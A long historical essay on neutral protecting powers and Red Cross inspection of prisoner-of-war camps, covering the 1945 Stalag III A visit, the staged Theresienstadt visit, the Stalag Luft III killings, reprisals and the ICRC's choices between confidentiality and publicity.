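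The historian Geoffrey Best thought that France made the proposal largely to please Moscow with an alternative to the ICRC. This is hard to reconcile with the Soviet response. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* records that the Soviet Union opposed both the committee and the resolution asking states to study the idea further, saying that the conventions had already solved the problem. Wylie and Crossland also point out that France had suggested a similar body in 1929. Lawyers were still debating the idea in 1964, but governments did not act on it.

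The ICRC nearly lost its place in the system. Moscow condemned the organisation's wartime record and boycotted the preparatory meetings. At a Red Cross conference in Stockholm in 1948, Harold Starr, the head of the American Red Cross delegation, proposed replacing the ICRC throughout the draft with an unnamed "competent international body". He argued that giving the ICRC a prominent role would discourage the Soviet Union and its neighbours from joining. Wylie and Crossland credit the ICRC's quiet diplomacy, and a speech by the South African Red Cross delegate, with defeating the proposal. The conventions therefore kept the ICRC as a fallback even though the Soviet bloc distrusted it, and the Communist side soon refused to let it in during the Korean War.

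### Why governments stopped appointing protecting powers

After 1949 some lawyers believed that appointing a protecting power had become almost compulsory. Frédéric Siordet of the ICRC called it *quasi obligatoire* and argued that a protecting power now represented every state that had joined the convention, not just the one that had chosen it. Yet the convention has no criteria for which states qualify and no procedure for choosing one. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* warned that the system would work only until a belligerent rejected every neutral its enemy nominated. By the end of 1959 the conventions had 77 ratifications and accessions, including the Soviet Union's, but the parties to each new war still had to agree on a protecting power.

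Few governments agreed on the appointment of a Protecting Power. After the Suez crisis of 1956, historians usually count three cases: India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961, the war between India and Pakistan in 1971 and the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina in 1982. Some lists also include the fighting between France and Tunisia at Bizerte in 1961. In the Falklands War, Switzerland looked after British interests in Argentina and Brazil looked after Argentine interests in Britain, but lawyers disagree about whether the two neutrals formally acted under the Geneva Conventions.

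Disputes over recognition were one reason for the decline. In Korea and Vietnam, rival governments each claimed to be the lawful government of the whole country. Agreeing on a neutral could look like accepting the enemy as a state, and each side tended to refuse relations with countries that recognised the other.

Acceptable neutrals had also become scarcer. The United States, the leading protecting power of the early First World War, now led one of the two Cold War blocs. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union had refused to accept that Switzerland was neutral because of Switzerland's dealings with Nazi Germany, and in late 1944 it publicly rebuffed a Swiss attempt to restore relations. During the Cold War, a small neutral state needed the trust of governments that disagreed about whether neutrality was possible at all.

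Governments still made some use of neutral diplomats. Since 1945, Switzerland has held as many as 24 mandates at one time, and it has looked after American interests in Iran. But most of these arrangements concern embassies and citizens where two states have broken off relations. They pose little risk to the host government, whereas a camp inspection may reveal how it treats its prisoners. This suggests that many governments objected less to neutral intermediaries than to formal inspection on an enemy's behalf.

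The ICRC offered captors an easier arrangement, because admitting its delegates implied nothing about the enemy government's legal status. A captor could also negotiate with one experienced organisation instead of starting afresh with a neutral state in each war. This alternative probably weakened the incentive to appoint protecting powers, though refusals to recognise the enemy would have remained a problem without it.

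States tried to repair the appointment procedure in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) covered the appointment of protecting powers and their substitute in Article 5, and the final protocol kept the subject there. Under that article, the ICRC may ask each belligerent for a list of at least five states it would accept as its own protecting power and another of at least five it would accept as its enemy's. If a state appears on both relevant lists, the ICRC seeks its agreement, so the enemies need not negotiate directly. The article also provides that an appointment does not affect the parties' legal status, which removes at least the legal objection based on recognition. If no state is acceptable, the parties must accept an offer from the ICRC or another impartial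 organisation to act as a substitute, but the substitute still cannot work without their consent.

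## What happened on a camp visit, and what it missed

A delegate allowed into a camp might have a single day to find out how thousands of men were living. On 8 February 1945 two ICRC delegates, Dr Marti and Dr Lehner, visited Stalag III A at Luckenwalde, south of Berlin. A Stalag was a German camp for captured soldiers below officer rank, but this one was also filling up with officers and men whom the Germans had marched west ahead of the Soviet army. The visit took place in the chaotic last months of the war, when food and transport were much scarcer than before. The delegates' report, the ICRC's *Stalag III A* (1945), still shows what delegates looked for and how they could respond to what they found.

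### Permission and notice

Commandants usually knew that a delegate was coming, because the 1929 convention entitled the captor's military authorities to notice. A complaint could prompt a visit. Edwin Plitt, the State Department official who dealt with prisoners of war, told Congress that when Washington learned that Germans had ill-treated American prisoners, it protested through the Swiss, who ordinarily sent someone to inspect the camp (House Committee on Military Affairs, *Investigations of the National War Effort*, 1945). Swiss diplomats also visited German prisoners in the United States, usually with a State Department officer. Plitt said that the Swiss let the officer attend as a courtesy.

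Today the ICRC settles the terms with the authorities before its first visit, through an exchange of letters, a minister's safe-conduct or a formal agreement. It sets five conditions, which it describes as non-negotiable. Aeschlimann (2005), writing as head of the ICRC's protection division, explains the reasons for them in *Protection of detainees*. The 1945 report meets some of these conditions better than others.

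| What the ICRC requires today | Why | What Marti and Lehner recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to every detainee it has arranged to see | The captor could otherwise show only the prisoners it treats well | The strength of the whole camp, with details of the British and American groups |
| Access to all the premises | The captor could otherwise hide people during the visit | Huts, tents, relief stores and the sick, but nothing about punishment cells |
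| Private interviews with detainees whom the delegates choose | Detainees can speak without guards or other prisoners listening | Statements by the prisoners' representatives, but not who else was present |
| Repeat visits | Delegates can check whether anyone has suffered for talking to them | A comparison with the previous visit and a dispute to raise again at the next |
| A list of detainees, or permission to make one | Delegates can follow each person through later transfers | Totals for each group and the names of a few men |

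### The commandant and the tour

A visit now begins with a meeting where the delegates tell officials what they intend to do and ask for the number of detainees, a list of their names and plans of the buildings. The officials can describe their difficulties and any changes since the last visit. They then accompany the delegates around the premises, including the kitchens, toilets, sickrooms, interrogation rooms and punishment cells.

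At Stalag III A the delegates counted 38,413 prisoners, of whom 24,136 had belonged to the camp before the evacuations, so more than 14,000 had arrived in a short time. About 4,600 American non-commissioned officers had arrived the evening before and were living in tents, 400 to a tent, on damp straw. Airmen of the Royal Air Force (RAF) slept 160 to a room in three-tiered bunks and had nowhere to wash.

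The delegates also copied out the ration scale. A prisoner's weekly ration included 2.2 kilograms of bread, 3.75 kilograms of potatoes and 150 grams of meat. The long-standing British group had 60 sick men in the camp and 40 more serious cases in hospital. About 120 others were in bad health but not ill enough for the infirmary, so they stayed in the huts with the fit men. A delegate who only toured the infirmary would have missed them. Marti and Lehner probably heard about them from the British doctor or the prisoners' representative.

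The delegates praised the commandant and his security officer, who they thought were doing all they could with limited means to improve conditions. The report offers some support for this, since the commandant was looking for wood shavings to replace the damp straw but could not get them. But delegates who hoped to return also had reason to be polite about the man who would let them in.

### The prisoners' representatives

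Much of what a delegate learned came from the prisoners' representatives, whom the report calls "camp leaders". The 1929 convention gave these men some protection. Article 42 barred captors from punishing a prisoner for a complaint, even an unfounded one. Article 44 allowed representatives to deal freely with the protecting power and required the captor to give them time to brief a successor before transferring them. Without that rule, a commandant could have got rid of a well-informed critic by moving him to another camp.

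Group Captain Willett, who spoke for the newly arrived RAF men, told the delegates that they had left Stalag Luft III, a camp for airmen, at six in the morning on 28 January and marched until 4 February in very cold weather. In that time they received two rations of bread, one of margarine and one of soup. They had earlier asked the Germans to prepare for an evacuation, but the Germans had ignored them. Willett did not object to the evacuation itself. He thought his men had survived only because of the Red Cross food they carried, and that many could not manage a second march.

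The American representative made a more serious accusation. He said that during the march from another camp, Sergeant Karl Johnson had stopped for a moment to shift his pack, and a sentry shot him through the head because he did not hurry enough. The delegates did not record whether the representative said this in private or was willing to accuse a guard in front of a German officer.

Representatives also had interests of their own. Willett wanted all the relief supplies for British and American prisoners addressed to him so that he could monitor them and prevent a black market. The delegates supported him. They may well have been right, but they did not record whether the Americans wanted a British officer to distribute their food. Willett also complained that British prisoners had to cook for officers of other nations. There were six of these officers. A private soldier with a grievance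 against his own representative would have had trouble getting it into a report that relied on representatives.

This is partly why the ICRC now chooses whom to interview. It assumes that each account is subjective and compares it with other accounts and what the delegates have seen.

### Demands, report and return

Delegates end a visit by telling the authorities what they have found and what they want done. At Stalag III A they argued at length with the commandant over who should control the parcels. They pointed out that a system run by the prisoners had worked in most other camps. They also argued that, because outsiders were supplying so much of the food and clothing, the prisoners' own leaders should be free to distribute it. They believed he had understood them, and they planned to raise the matter again on their next visit.

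When Willett asked about a Canadian airman whom the Germans had sent to a prison in Graudenz, the delegates agreed to ask the German armed forces high command, the Oberkommando der Wehrmacht (OKW). They recorded Johnson's name and service number but no plan to ask for an investigation into his death.

The largest request went to the ICRC's own depot. A delegate leaving for Lübeck was to have 80,000 food parcels sent at once, two for each of an expected 40,000 prisoners. Two evacuated camps had left 55,000 and 11,600 parcels in their stores, but the delegates had no lorries to recover them. More pressure on the commandant would not have helped, since he did not have the food either.

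News of the visit then took 25 days to reach London. The ICRC telegraphed a summary from Geneva on 2 March, and it arrived on 5 March. The English translation of the written report gives 231 RAF officers from Stalag Luft III, but the telegram gives 1,231. The higher number is more plausible, because the evacuation plan had assigned 1,400 British airmen to Stalag III A. Reports gathered this quickly could miscount prisoners by a thousand and still describe the state of a camp accurately.

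Delegates needed a return visit to find out whether the captor had kept its promises. At Stalag XII D on 10 February, for example, the Germans promised ICRC delegates that they would improve or close an infirmary the delegates considered totally inadequate. Telegrams from the ICRC to London in March refer to earlier reports on several camps, which gives some idea of how often delegates came back. They returned to Stalag XII A after 11 weeks and reported that discipline had eased. They returned to Stalag XIII C after four and a half months and reported that the Germans had recently cut rations. With gaps that long, a prisoner who suffered for talking to a delegate in September might have had to wait until February to tell him.

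### The scale of the visits

ICRC delegates began inspecting camps in January 1915. By the ICRC's count, they made 54 missions to 524 prisoner-of-war camps during the First World War, travelling as far as Siberia, Burma and Japan. The ICRC's *150 years humanitarian action protecting prisoners and detainees* gives a figure of over 500 visits, which is a different measure because a delegate could visit the same camp more than once.

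Totals for the Second World War have the same problem. Beaumont, in *How the Red Cross once skated on thin ice*, credits the ICRC with 11,000 camp visits. The Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period* reports that 179 delegates visited 12,750 prisoner-of-war camps in 41 countries. The figure of 12,750 is easier to believe if it includes repeat visits or counts small work detachments as camps. Either total shows that the ICRC was very active, but neither shows what share of prisoners met a delegate.

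The ICRC's *El CICR y la Segunda Guerra Mundial* (1998) dates its first visits of the war to 23–26 September 1939, when a delegate entered three camps for Polish prisoners in Germany. By the end of the war the ICRC had about 30 delegates in Germany. It considered this number "totally inadequate", but Germany refused to admit more. By limiting the number of delegates, Germany could respect the right to visit any camp and still ensure that delegates rarely reached most of them.

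The places that the ICRC visits today are usually much smaller than Stalag III A. In 2004, according to Aeschlimann, ICRC delegates visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places, an average of about 235 in each. Stalag III A held more than 160 times that average.

### What nearly a thousand reports showed

The historian Vasilis Vourkoutiotis has made the fullest use of the visit reports. He compared the OKW's orders with reports of almost a thousand visits by ICRC and protecting-power inspectors. The reports, from the national archives of Britain, the United States and Canada, covered most of the British and American prisoners in German transit camps, ordinary camps and officers' camps. He assessed material conditions separately from harassment and serious breaches of the convention.

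He concluded that the inspectors found material conditions "satisfactory" for most of the war, and that the German armed forces rarely mistreated prisoners once Germany had accepted them as prisoners of war. With so many reports from different years and camps, a few lenient delegates or unusually good camps are unlikely to explain the result. The finding is also more credible because two separate bodies, the ICRC and the protecting power, were inspecting the same system.

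Plitt's evidence to Congress is consistent with this. He said that Swiss reports of maltreatment had reached Washington from the beginning, but that they concerned minor matters until early December 1944. But his evidence doesn't independently confirm the point, because much of what Washington knew came from the same inspectors. Before the Allied armies entered Germany, Washington's main other source was exchanged prisoners.

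The finding applies only to people whom Germany had accepted as prisoners. Delegates could not visit a soldier whom the Germans shot while he was surrendering, because he never reached a camp. The finding also does not cover everything that happened to accepted prisoners, because other German organisations sometimes took them from the army. Plitt told Congress that it was possible to make progress with a camp commander from the Wehrmacht, the regular armed forces, but that dealing with one from the Gestapo or the SS was "quite another story".

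Some camps were also easier to inspect than others. ICRC delegates who visited a transit camp for captured airmen in January 1945 had an "excellent impression" and heard no complaints. The camp had a permanent staff of 44 prisoners, and about 2,000 others passed through each month. The permanent staff had beds with spring mattresses or wooden frames, and their mail arrived satisfactorily. A delegate who came for a day could learn a lot about them but would meet very few of the men in transit.

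"Satisfactory" was also a relative standard. The 1929 convention measured food and housing against what the captor gave its own troops at base camps, and prisoners' rations often looked adequate only because of parcels from home. The word shows that inspectors thought the camps acceptable in wartime, but not how much the Germans had done to make them so.

Vourkoutiotis's conclusion seems sound for British and American prisoners in the main camps of the German armed forces, but it is weak evidence about anyone the delegates did not see.

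### Prisoners outside the main camp

In 1917 armies on the Western Front put prisoners to work in labour companies close to the fighting and kept neutral inspectors away from them. Some of these men worked within range of their own side's guns. Surprise visits and private interviews could not have helped, because no delegate could reach the prisoners. Full lists might have done more, because if a captor had to report where it sent each man, the home state and the ICRC would at least have known how many prisoners were at the front and whom to ask about them. Delegates could also have interviewed men who returned to an ordinary camp because of illness or injury.

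Work detachments were a more widespread gap in camp visits during the Second World War. The convention allowed delegates to visit them, but the detachments were small and scattered, and 30 delegates could not reach them all. The roll of Stalag XIII C in February 1945 listed 95 British and 719 Australian prisoners, yet only 103 "Anglo-Saxons" were in the camp when delegates came. Of the 455 Indian prisoners at Stalag XII D, 59 were in camp and 48 in hospital, and there were 11 Indian detachments outside. The Indians' representative was away that day, so the delegates did not hear from him.

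A visit to the main camp could still reveal problems in the work detachments. At Stalag III A, Marti and Lehner noted that more and more men were arriving from detachments with chronic illnesses. They could not tell from this which detachments were harming their workers, but a delegate with a list of names could have asked each sick man where he had been working and then chosen which detachments to visit. Repeat visits to the main camp would have shown whether the same detachments kept sending back sick men.

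Germany could also move prisoners out of the camps that it opened to delegates. In February 1945 it took about 350 American soldiers from Stalag IX-B at Bad Orb, choosing many of them because they were Jewish or the guards thought they were. It sent them to Berga, a satellite of the Buchenwald concentration camp, and made them dig tunnels under SS control. No delegate saw them at work, and about a fifth of them died there or on the march away as the Allies approached.

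Germany had accepted these men as prisoners of war, so Berga is a serious exception to the general picture. It also shows how easily a captor could get around inspection. The Germans let the ICRC act for prisoners in the ordinary camps, but the Jewish Virtual Library's *What the World Knew* recounts that they refused to let it intervene in the concentration camps. Transferring a soldier from an ordinary camp to a concentration camp was enough to hide him from inspectors.

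A full list of prisoners would have been the most useful safeguard, provided somebody checked it quickly and the captor felt obliged to answer questions about it. The ICRC's standard working procedures now provide for regular notice of every detainee's capture, transfer, release, escape and death. With an earlier roll from Bad Orb, a delegate could have noticed that 350 men had gone and demanded to know where they were. Private interviews with the men left behind could have told him how the guards had chosen the 350. A surprise visit would not have helped until someone knew where to go. Even then, the SS might have refused to open the gate, and the whole affair lasted only a few months, while some camps were going four months or more between visits.

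### Prisoners who were afraid to speak

Visiting a prisoner was of limited use if he was afraid to complain. According to the ICRC, its delegates had limited time in the few camps that Japan opened to them and could not talk freely with the prisoners. A delegate could still see whether the men were thin or the huts crowded. But beatings and threats often leave no visible signs on the day of a visit, and prisoners could hardly tell him about them in front of the people responsible.

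Even when no guard can hear, some of the other prisoners may be informers. ICRC delegates therefore choose where to hold the interview, which can be in a cell, a library or a corner of the exercise yard. They set no time limit, within reason, and pass on what a detainee tells them only if he agrees.

The captor will still know which prisoners the delegate spoke to. If the delegate sees only three men and then complains about beatings, the guards can easily guess who told him. If he sees many more, the source is harder to identify, and he is more likely to hear about the abuse.

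Suppose that guards have beaten 2 per cent of the prisoners in a large camp and that the delegate picks people at random. The chance that he meets at least one victim in n interviews is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

or about 0.33 for 20 interviews and 0.87 for 100. If only one victim in four is willing to talk, then only 0.5 per cent of the prisoners can give him the information, and his chance of hearing about the beatings in 100 interviews falls to 0.39. If the commandant chooses the interviewees, the number of interviews hardly matters, because he can leave the victims out.

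Even split between them, a hundred ten-minute interviews would have taken Marti and Lehner more than eight hours, leaving no time for the commandant, the tour or the hospital. Delegates in very large camps therefore relied on representatives, but a representative who was frightened or badly informed could leave the delegate ignorant of what thousands of men knew.

Repeat visits give some protection to a prisoner who talks to a delegate. Guards have more reason to leave him alone if they expect a delegate to ask for him by name in a month. For this to work, delegates must return, and they need a list of prisoners so that the captor can't claim it never held him. Without these safeguards, prisoners had to rely on the captor to obey the convention's ban on punishing complaints, which they could do little to enforce themselves.

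### The staged visit to Theresienstadt

On 23 June 1944 the ICRC delegate Maurice Rossel visited Theresienstadt, a ghetto in German-occupied Bohemia where the SS held Jews before deporting many of them to be killed. The inmates were civilians, so the 1929 convention gave neither them nor Rossel any rights. Aeschlimann calls Theresienstadt a "model" Potemkin camp, one the Germans had dressed up to deceive outsiders. SS officers escorted Rossel throughout and did not let him speak to the inmates in private. He left without understanding what the place was or what would happen to its inmates, and German propagandists used his visit and his report to hide the truth about the camps.

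The ICRC had practical reasons to go. Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, shows that the visit was part of a wider scheme to send food to people in the camps. Early in 1944 the ICRC received money from an American Jewish relief organisation and set aside 119,000 Swiss francs of it for parcels to Theresienstadt. The Allies, who controlled what passed through their blockade, wanted assurance that the Germans would not take the food, and they accepted visits by delegates as a guarantee. The ICRC therefore needed German permission to visit before it could send more relief, which gave it a reason not to offend its hosts. Farré asks whether it knowingly played along with the propaganda so that its delegates could get into other camps, but does not settle the question.

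Rossel's own failings partly explain what the visit missed. The ICRC's research guide to the period describes him as inexperienced, and historians still argue about why the organisation chose him. A more experienced delegate might have been more suspicious and written a more guarded report, but it is less clear that he could have found out the truth under the same conditions. Roland Marti, who headed the ICRC delegation in Germany and knew its prison camps well, visited Buchenwald and Dachau that summer. Farré writes that visits to concentration camps usually amounted to a meeting with the officers, gave delegates no control over how the parcels were distributed and probably left the ICRC "duped". Marti was able to report in detail on Stalag III A six months later because he could walk around the camp, count the sick and hear from the prisoners.

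In September 2026 an ICRC team met officials at an Israeli military detention facility and toured parts of it. The ICRC no longer counts such a limited meeting as a visit. The ICRC (2026) called it a step towards "resuming proper visits" and continued to negotiate the terms.

The visit to Theresienstadt most obviously lacked private interviews, and Aeschlimann traces the strict visiting rules of 1949 partly to Rossel's experience there. But a right to talk alone might not have been enough, because the inmates knew that the SS would still control them after Rossel left, and a stranger who stayed for a day could not protect them. Rossel would have needed to speak to many people and choose them himself, so that no inmate stood out and the SS could not coach them all.

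A full list could have exposed part of the deception without anyone having to take that risk. In May 1944, to make the ghetto look less crowded, the Germans deported about 7,500 people from it to Auschwitz. A delegate with a list of the inmates from April could have asked to see some of those people in June. The SS might have lied about where they had gone, but it would have had to support the lie with letters or witnesses, which the delegate could have tried to check. Repeat visits would have forced the Germans to keep the ghetto presentable for months or explain why they would not allow a delegate back.

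Unannounced visits would have done even more damage to a deception that depended on preparing streets, buildings and people for a particular date. Yet they are not among the ICRC's five conditions, and Aeschlimann lists them among the extra terms that it may negotiate. An army can plausibly say that it needs notice for security, and a captor can keep an unexpected visitor waiting at the gate while it hides the evidence. The ICRC's conditions instead require that delegates be able to return as often as they need to.

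## What happened to the reports: protest, secrecy and publicity

A delegate could settle some complaints before he left the camp. At one German camp, patients were developing bed sores because the beds in the sick quarters were no better than those in the barracks. According to a wartime report that the ICRC (2025) has put online, the protecting power's delegate raised this with the camp authorities. They told him they had material ready for better mattresses, and agreed that the prisoners could do the work and use Red Cross packing material as stuffing.

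The commandant could grant this because it required almost nothing of him. He could not increase a ration that Berlin had set, and he was unlikely to investigate a shooting by his own guards thoroughly. Complaints about rations or shootings had to go through governments.

### The route of a protest

The delegate reported to his own government, which informed the prisoners' home state. Hansard records that in November 1943 the British Secretary of State for War, Sir James Grigg, told the House of Commons that the War Office received the protecting power's full reports in less than two months on average. British diplomats in Bern telegraphed summaries of important reports, which reached London just over three weeks after the visit. Reports had taken considerably longer the previous winter and spring because the German occupation of Vichy France had interrupted communications.

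If the home state decided to protest, its note had to pass through the neutral's capital. Zayas (1989), in *The Wehrmacht War Crimes Bureau, 1939-1945*, describes the route of a German note. The German Foreign Office sent it to the German embassy in Bern, which passed it to the Swiss foreign ministry. The Swiss telegraphed it to their embassy in London or Washington, which raised it with the British or American government. After an investigation, that government telegraphed its answer to its own embassy in Bern. The Swiss foreign ministry then had its embassy in Berlin deliver the answer to the German Foreign Office.

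Preparing the note also took time. The War Crimes Bureau, a German military office that collected evidence against the Allies, drafted some of the protests. The treatment of German prisoners was perhaps the most frequent subject, as when British commandos shackled German soldiers at Dieppe in 1942. In another case, Private Hans Greiss swore that American troops had made him and other prisoners dig trenches near Jülich in November 1944, under fire from German guns. Two men died and twenty were wounded. The Bureau sent his statement to the armed forces' operations staff on 20 December, and the Foreign Office protested on 26 January 1945, at least eight weeks after the shelling. A protest that slow might change how an army later used its prisoners, but it could not protect men already under fire.

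A captor's foreign ministry also depended on the military for its answer, because the military held the prisoners and had the facts. In February 1941 American diplomats asked Berlin about six British soldiers whom the Germans had captured and then shot in a forest at Dieppe. The ICRC's *U.S. v. Ernst von Weizsaecker et al*, extracts from the 1949 judgment of an American tribunal at Nuremberg on German diplomats and officials, shows that the foreign minister's office told Erich Albrecht, a legal official, to find out the facts. But the office added that Germany should reject the American note "in the sharpest terms". Albrecht wrote to the military department in charge of prisoners. The tribunal could not discover whether the department answered him or what Germany told the Americans.

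### What protests achieved

The Dieppe inquiry took place when, as Wylie and Crossland found, most British protests through American diplomats in Berlin received satisfactory replies. Their finding shows that German officials took the notes seriously enough to answer them properly, but not how often prisoners' lives improved. A government might be satisfied with a promise of better heating that the camp never carried out. The total also counts a complaint about late mail the same as one about a killing. Protests probably worked best when the captor could fix the problem easily and without admitting a crime.

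The influence of the neutral state also mattered. According to Wylie and Crossland, Washington came close to persuading Britain and Germany to hold face-to-face talks about prisoners in the spring of 1941. Switzerland, which later took over, had much less political influence, but it benefited from representing both sides and helped prevent several crises over prisoners. Both governments sometimes complained about the wording of Swiss inspection reports or thought that Bern had exceeded its authority, but they generally thought highly of the Swiss diplomats.

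### The fifty airmen from Stalag Luft III

The killing of fifty recaptured airmen in 1944 tested whether protest could work against a crime that the captor's leader had ordered himself. On the night of 24–25 March, 76 Allied officers escaped through a tunnel from Stalag Luft III, at Sagan in Silesia. Hitler ordered more than half of them killed. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. Gestapo officers collected recaptured men from local jails at night, drove them to a roadside near a crematorium and shot them in the back. They then reported to Berlin that the men had been trying to escape.

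On 17 April a Swiss inspector made a routine visit to the camp. German officials gave him the names of 47 officers who they claimed had died while resisting arrest or trying to escape again. In fact 50 were already dead, so Swiss inquiries could not have saved any of them. The dates below come from Hansard (1944) and the Nuremberg judgment.

| Date in 1944 | Event | Days since the Swiss visit |
|---|---|---|
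| 17 April | The Swiss inspector learns of 47 deaths | 0 |
| About 15 May | The news reaches the British Foreign Office | 28 |
| 26 May | Switzerland questions the German Foreign Office | 39 |
| 6 June | Germany admits to 50 deaths and repeats its explanation | 50 |
| 23 June | Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, accuses Germany of murder | 67 |
| 26 June | Switzerland asks again | 70 |
| 21 July | Germany refuses to say more | 95 |

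London could test the German explanation because it had other witnesses. Group Captain Massey, who had represented the prisoners at Stalag Luft III, had recently been repatriated with other officers. Eden used their sworn statements in his speech of 23 June, recorded in Hansard. Survivors of a Gestapo prison at Görlitz had seen guards drive some of the victims away in handcuffs. No one had been wounded, which would be very odd if fifty men had been shot in struggles and chases. The Germans had also cremated the bodies, which they had not done with any other British prisoner, as far as London or the Swiss knew.

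The timing was suspicious too. On 6 April the commandant told Massey that 41 men were dead. On the same day the Gestapo took eight more men from Görlitz, and six of them later died. On 17 April the Germans gave the Swiss inspector a figure of 47 dead.

The Swiss obtained the names of most of the dead, which allowed Britain to inform their families. They also made Germany give a written explanation that Britain could check. According to Hansard, Britain asked them to look for other unreported killings. But the inquiries did not get the truth from Germany, and nobody was punished during the war.

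They also led the killers to make their false reports more convincing. The prosecution said that Gestapo headquarters told its regional offices to rewrite their identical reports to be more varied and "more realistic", because Swiss representatives would probably want to see where each man had died. At the Foreign Office, Albrecht and Ambassador Karl Ritter could see that the police reports were fictitious. Albrecht claimed that he used them to draft a reply after consulting Ritter, and that both men then advised the foreign minister not to send it.

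In *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), the U.S. Military Tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Ritter for helping to draft the false account that Germany gave the Swiss. The judges reasoned that a protecting power could not restrain a captor that could lie to it with impunity, so the duty to answer its questions had to include a duty to answer truthfully. In December 1949 the tribunal rejected Ritter's challenge to the conviction. The conviction gave later officials a personal reason not to lie to a protecting power, but it came five years too late to deter the men who wrote the note of 6 June.

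Eden's speech gave Berlin a pretext for ending the correspondence. The Prisoner of War (1944), a journal for prisoners' relatives, told its readers that Germany was refusing to report further because Eden had made an "unheard of allegation". According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that the German reply was "in effect a refusal to give further information". Britain probably lost little, since the only evidence Germany had to offer was invented. The speech could have done more harm if the German Foreign Office had been trying to get an honest answer from the army.

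Britain did not take reprisals against its German prisoners, but Eden promised that those responsible would face justice after the war, and a British court tried eighteen men in 1947. Grigg later told the Commons that the government had learned of 33 other violent deaths of British prisoners in Germany, 27 of them allegedly during escapes. According to Hansard, Britain had protested about all 33 through the Swiss and was keeping a record for the War Criminals Commission. It is unclear how many of those deaths were murders, but the protests over Stalag Luft III had plainly not convinced the British government that German explanations were true.

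### Reports as grounds for retaliation

Eden promised trials based on what the Swiss had learned, but a government could also use a neutral report to justify hurting the prisoners it held. In *A Scrap of Paper*, Hull (2014) compares how Germany, Britain and France made decisions during the First World War, with reprisals as one of her seven cases. She finds that France, unlike Germany, tended to rely on neutral inspection reports. This makes the French reprisals easier to defend as a response to real breaches, but it also means that inspections meant to protect one group of captives were used to justify mistreating another.

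Accurate information did not make French threats effective either. Germany held many more prisoners than France, so it could do more damage in any exchange of reprisals. Wylie and Cameron quote Lord Phillimore, a British judge, who thought reprisals "of no use unless you are the stronger side". Correspondence with the ICRC in late 1915 shows how frustrated French officials were at being unable to match German measures. They even considered singling out German aristocrats among their prisoners.

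The belligerents had also never agreed on what evidence a government needed before it retaliated. One government could treat a delegate's criticism of a camp as proof of a deliberate breach, while its enemy blamed the same problem on shortages. Both could quote the delegate selectively to accuse each other of bad faith. A delegate who described abuse frankly might therefore help the men he had visited but endanger prisoners in another country.

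Governments sometimes retaliated against each other by restricting inspections. For a time in 1918, France and Germany each stopped neutral visitors from talking to prisoners out of the guards' hearing. Wylie and Cameron take this as evidence that both governments valued the private interviews, since withdrawing them would have had little point if the other side did not want them. By then, Spanish diplomats in Germany were so frustrated that Spain considered giving up its work as a protecting power.

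### From published reports to confidential ones

The ICRC recounts that during the First World War it submitted its reports to the governments concerned but also published and sold them. Readers in neutral and belligerent countries could learn about camps in Germany, Britain, Russia, Turkey and India from observers who worked for neither side. The series included a December 1915 report on the Moroccan camps, but it did not stop Germany from using its "reprisal camps" to make France move German prisoners out of North Africa.

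Wylie and Crossland argue that the ICRC had increasingly abandoned public advocacy since the early 1940s and that the Korean War confirmed the change. The United Nations command in Korea insisted on seeing the delegates' camp reports and commenting on them before they went to New York. It also tried to reduce the delegates' status from "accredited" to "invited". The ICRC chose not to make an issue of the command's troubles in its camps. In January 1953 its president, Paul Ruegger, told the British foreign secretary that American inexperience in running camps "sometimes led them astray", but that the command was doing its best. Western governments welcomed this approach. Wylie and Crossland think it was probably wise in the Cold War but left the conventions largely unsupervised and let belligerents ignore them without serious censure.

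Today the ICRC normally gives its findings only to the authorities responsible for the detainees, although in wars between states it has also sent reports on prisoners of war to their home states. It does not promise silence in every case. Under guidelines that it published in 2005, it may condemn violations publicly if four conditions are met:

- the violations are major and either repeated or likely to be;
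- its delegates have witnessed them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them;
- confidential approaches have failed to end them;
- publicity is in the interest of the people affected.

The ICRC also reserves the right to publish a whole report if a government releases only the flattering parts. This gives some protection against the kind of propaganda Germany made out of the Theresienstadt visit, provided the delegate understood what he saw.

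The last two conditions leave a lot to judgement. A captor may make small improvements for months, so that confidential talks never quite fail. The ICRC must also guess whether publicity will help prisoners, knowing that the captor may respond by shutting delegates out.

### Going public: Iran and Iraq

The ICRC took that risk during the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. On 7 May 1983, after more than two years of private approaches, it appealed to all the states that had joined the Geneva Conventions. It accused both belligerents of grave violations, including the summary execution of captured soldiers, and asked other governments to press them to obey the law. It appealed again in February 1984.

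Neither appeal secured regular access to the prisoners. Iran, which held far more of them than Iraq did, repeatedly interrupted visits. In October 1984 violence broke out while delegates were visiting the Iranian camp at Gorgan, and several prisoners died. Iran blamed the delegates and suspended their work. Iraq continued to admit delegates to some camps but hid many other Iranian prisoners from them. A United Nations mission toured camps in both countries in January 1985 and found serious ill-treatment on each side.

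Publicity alone does not explain why Iran closed its camps to the ICRC. Iran had obstructed the ICRC before the appeal of May 1983, and the obstruction was one reason for the appeal. No one can know how many prisoners would have died if the ICRC had stayed silent. But the appeals did not produce the outside pressure the ICRC intended. Several of the governments that received them were selling arms to one or both belligerents, and many feared an Iranian victory more than they cared about Iraqi conduct. In terms of the earlier model, the ICRC made abuse more likely to become known, but the belligerents had little to lose from exposure.

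### Keeping quiet: Abu Ghraib

In Iraq in 2003 the ICRC kept its findings confidential, and at first this brought some results. In May it sent the American-led coalition a memorandum based on more than 200 allegations that soldiers had ill-treated prisoners of war during capture and interrogation. The coalition then stopped making foreign detainees wear wristbands marked "terrorist". In July the ICRC raised about fifty allegations against military intelligence staff at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. According to a later ICRC report, ill-treatment by interrogators there declined sharply and even stopped, although the interrogations continued.

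The same method failed at Abu Ghraib, a prison west of Baghdad where most of the detainees were civilians, not prisoners of war. In October 2003 ICRC delegates found guards keeping men naked in dark, empty concrete cells. The delegates broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and a military intelligence officer told them this was "part of the process". The ICRC sent the coalition its written findings in November. In late December the Americans replied that military necessity limited the protection owed to some detainees. Guards took several of the best-known photographs of abuse in early November, weeks after the delegates had objected.

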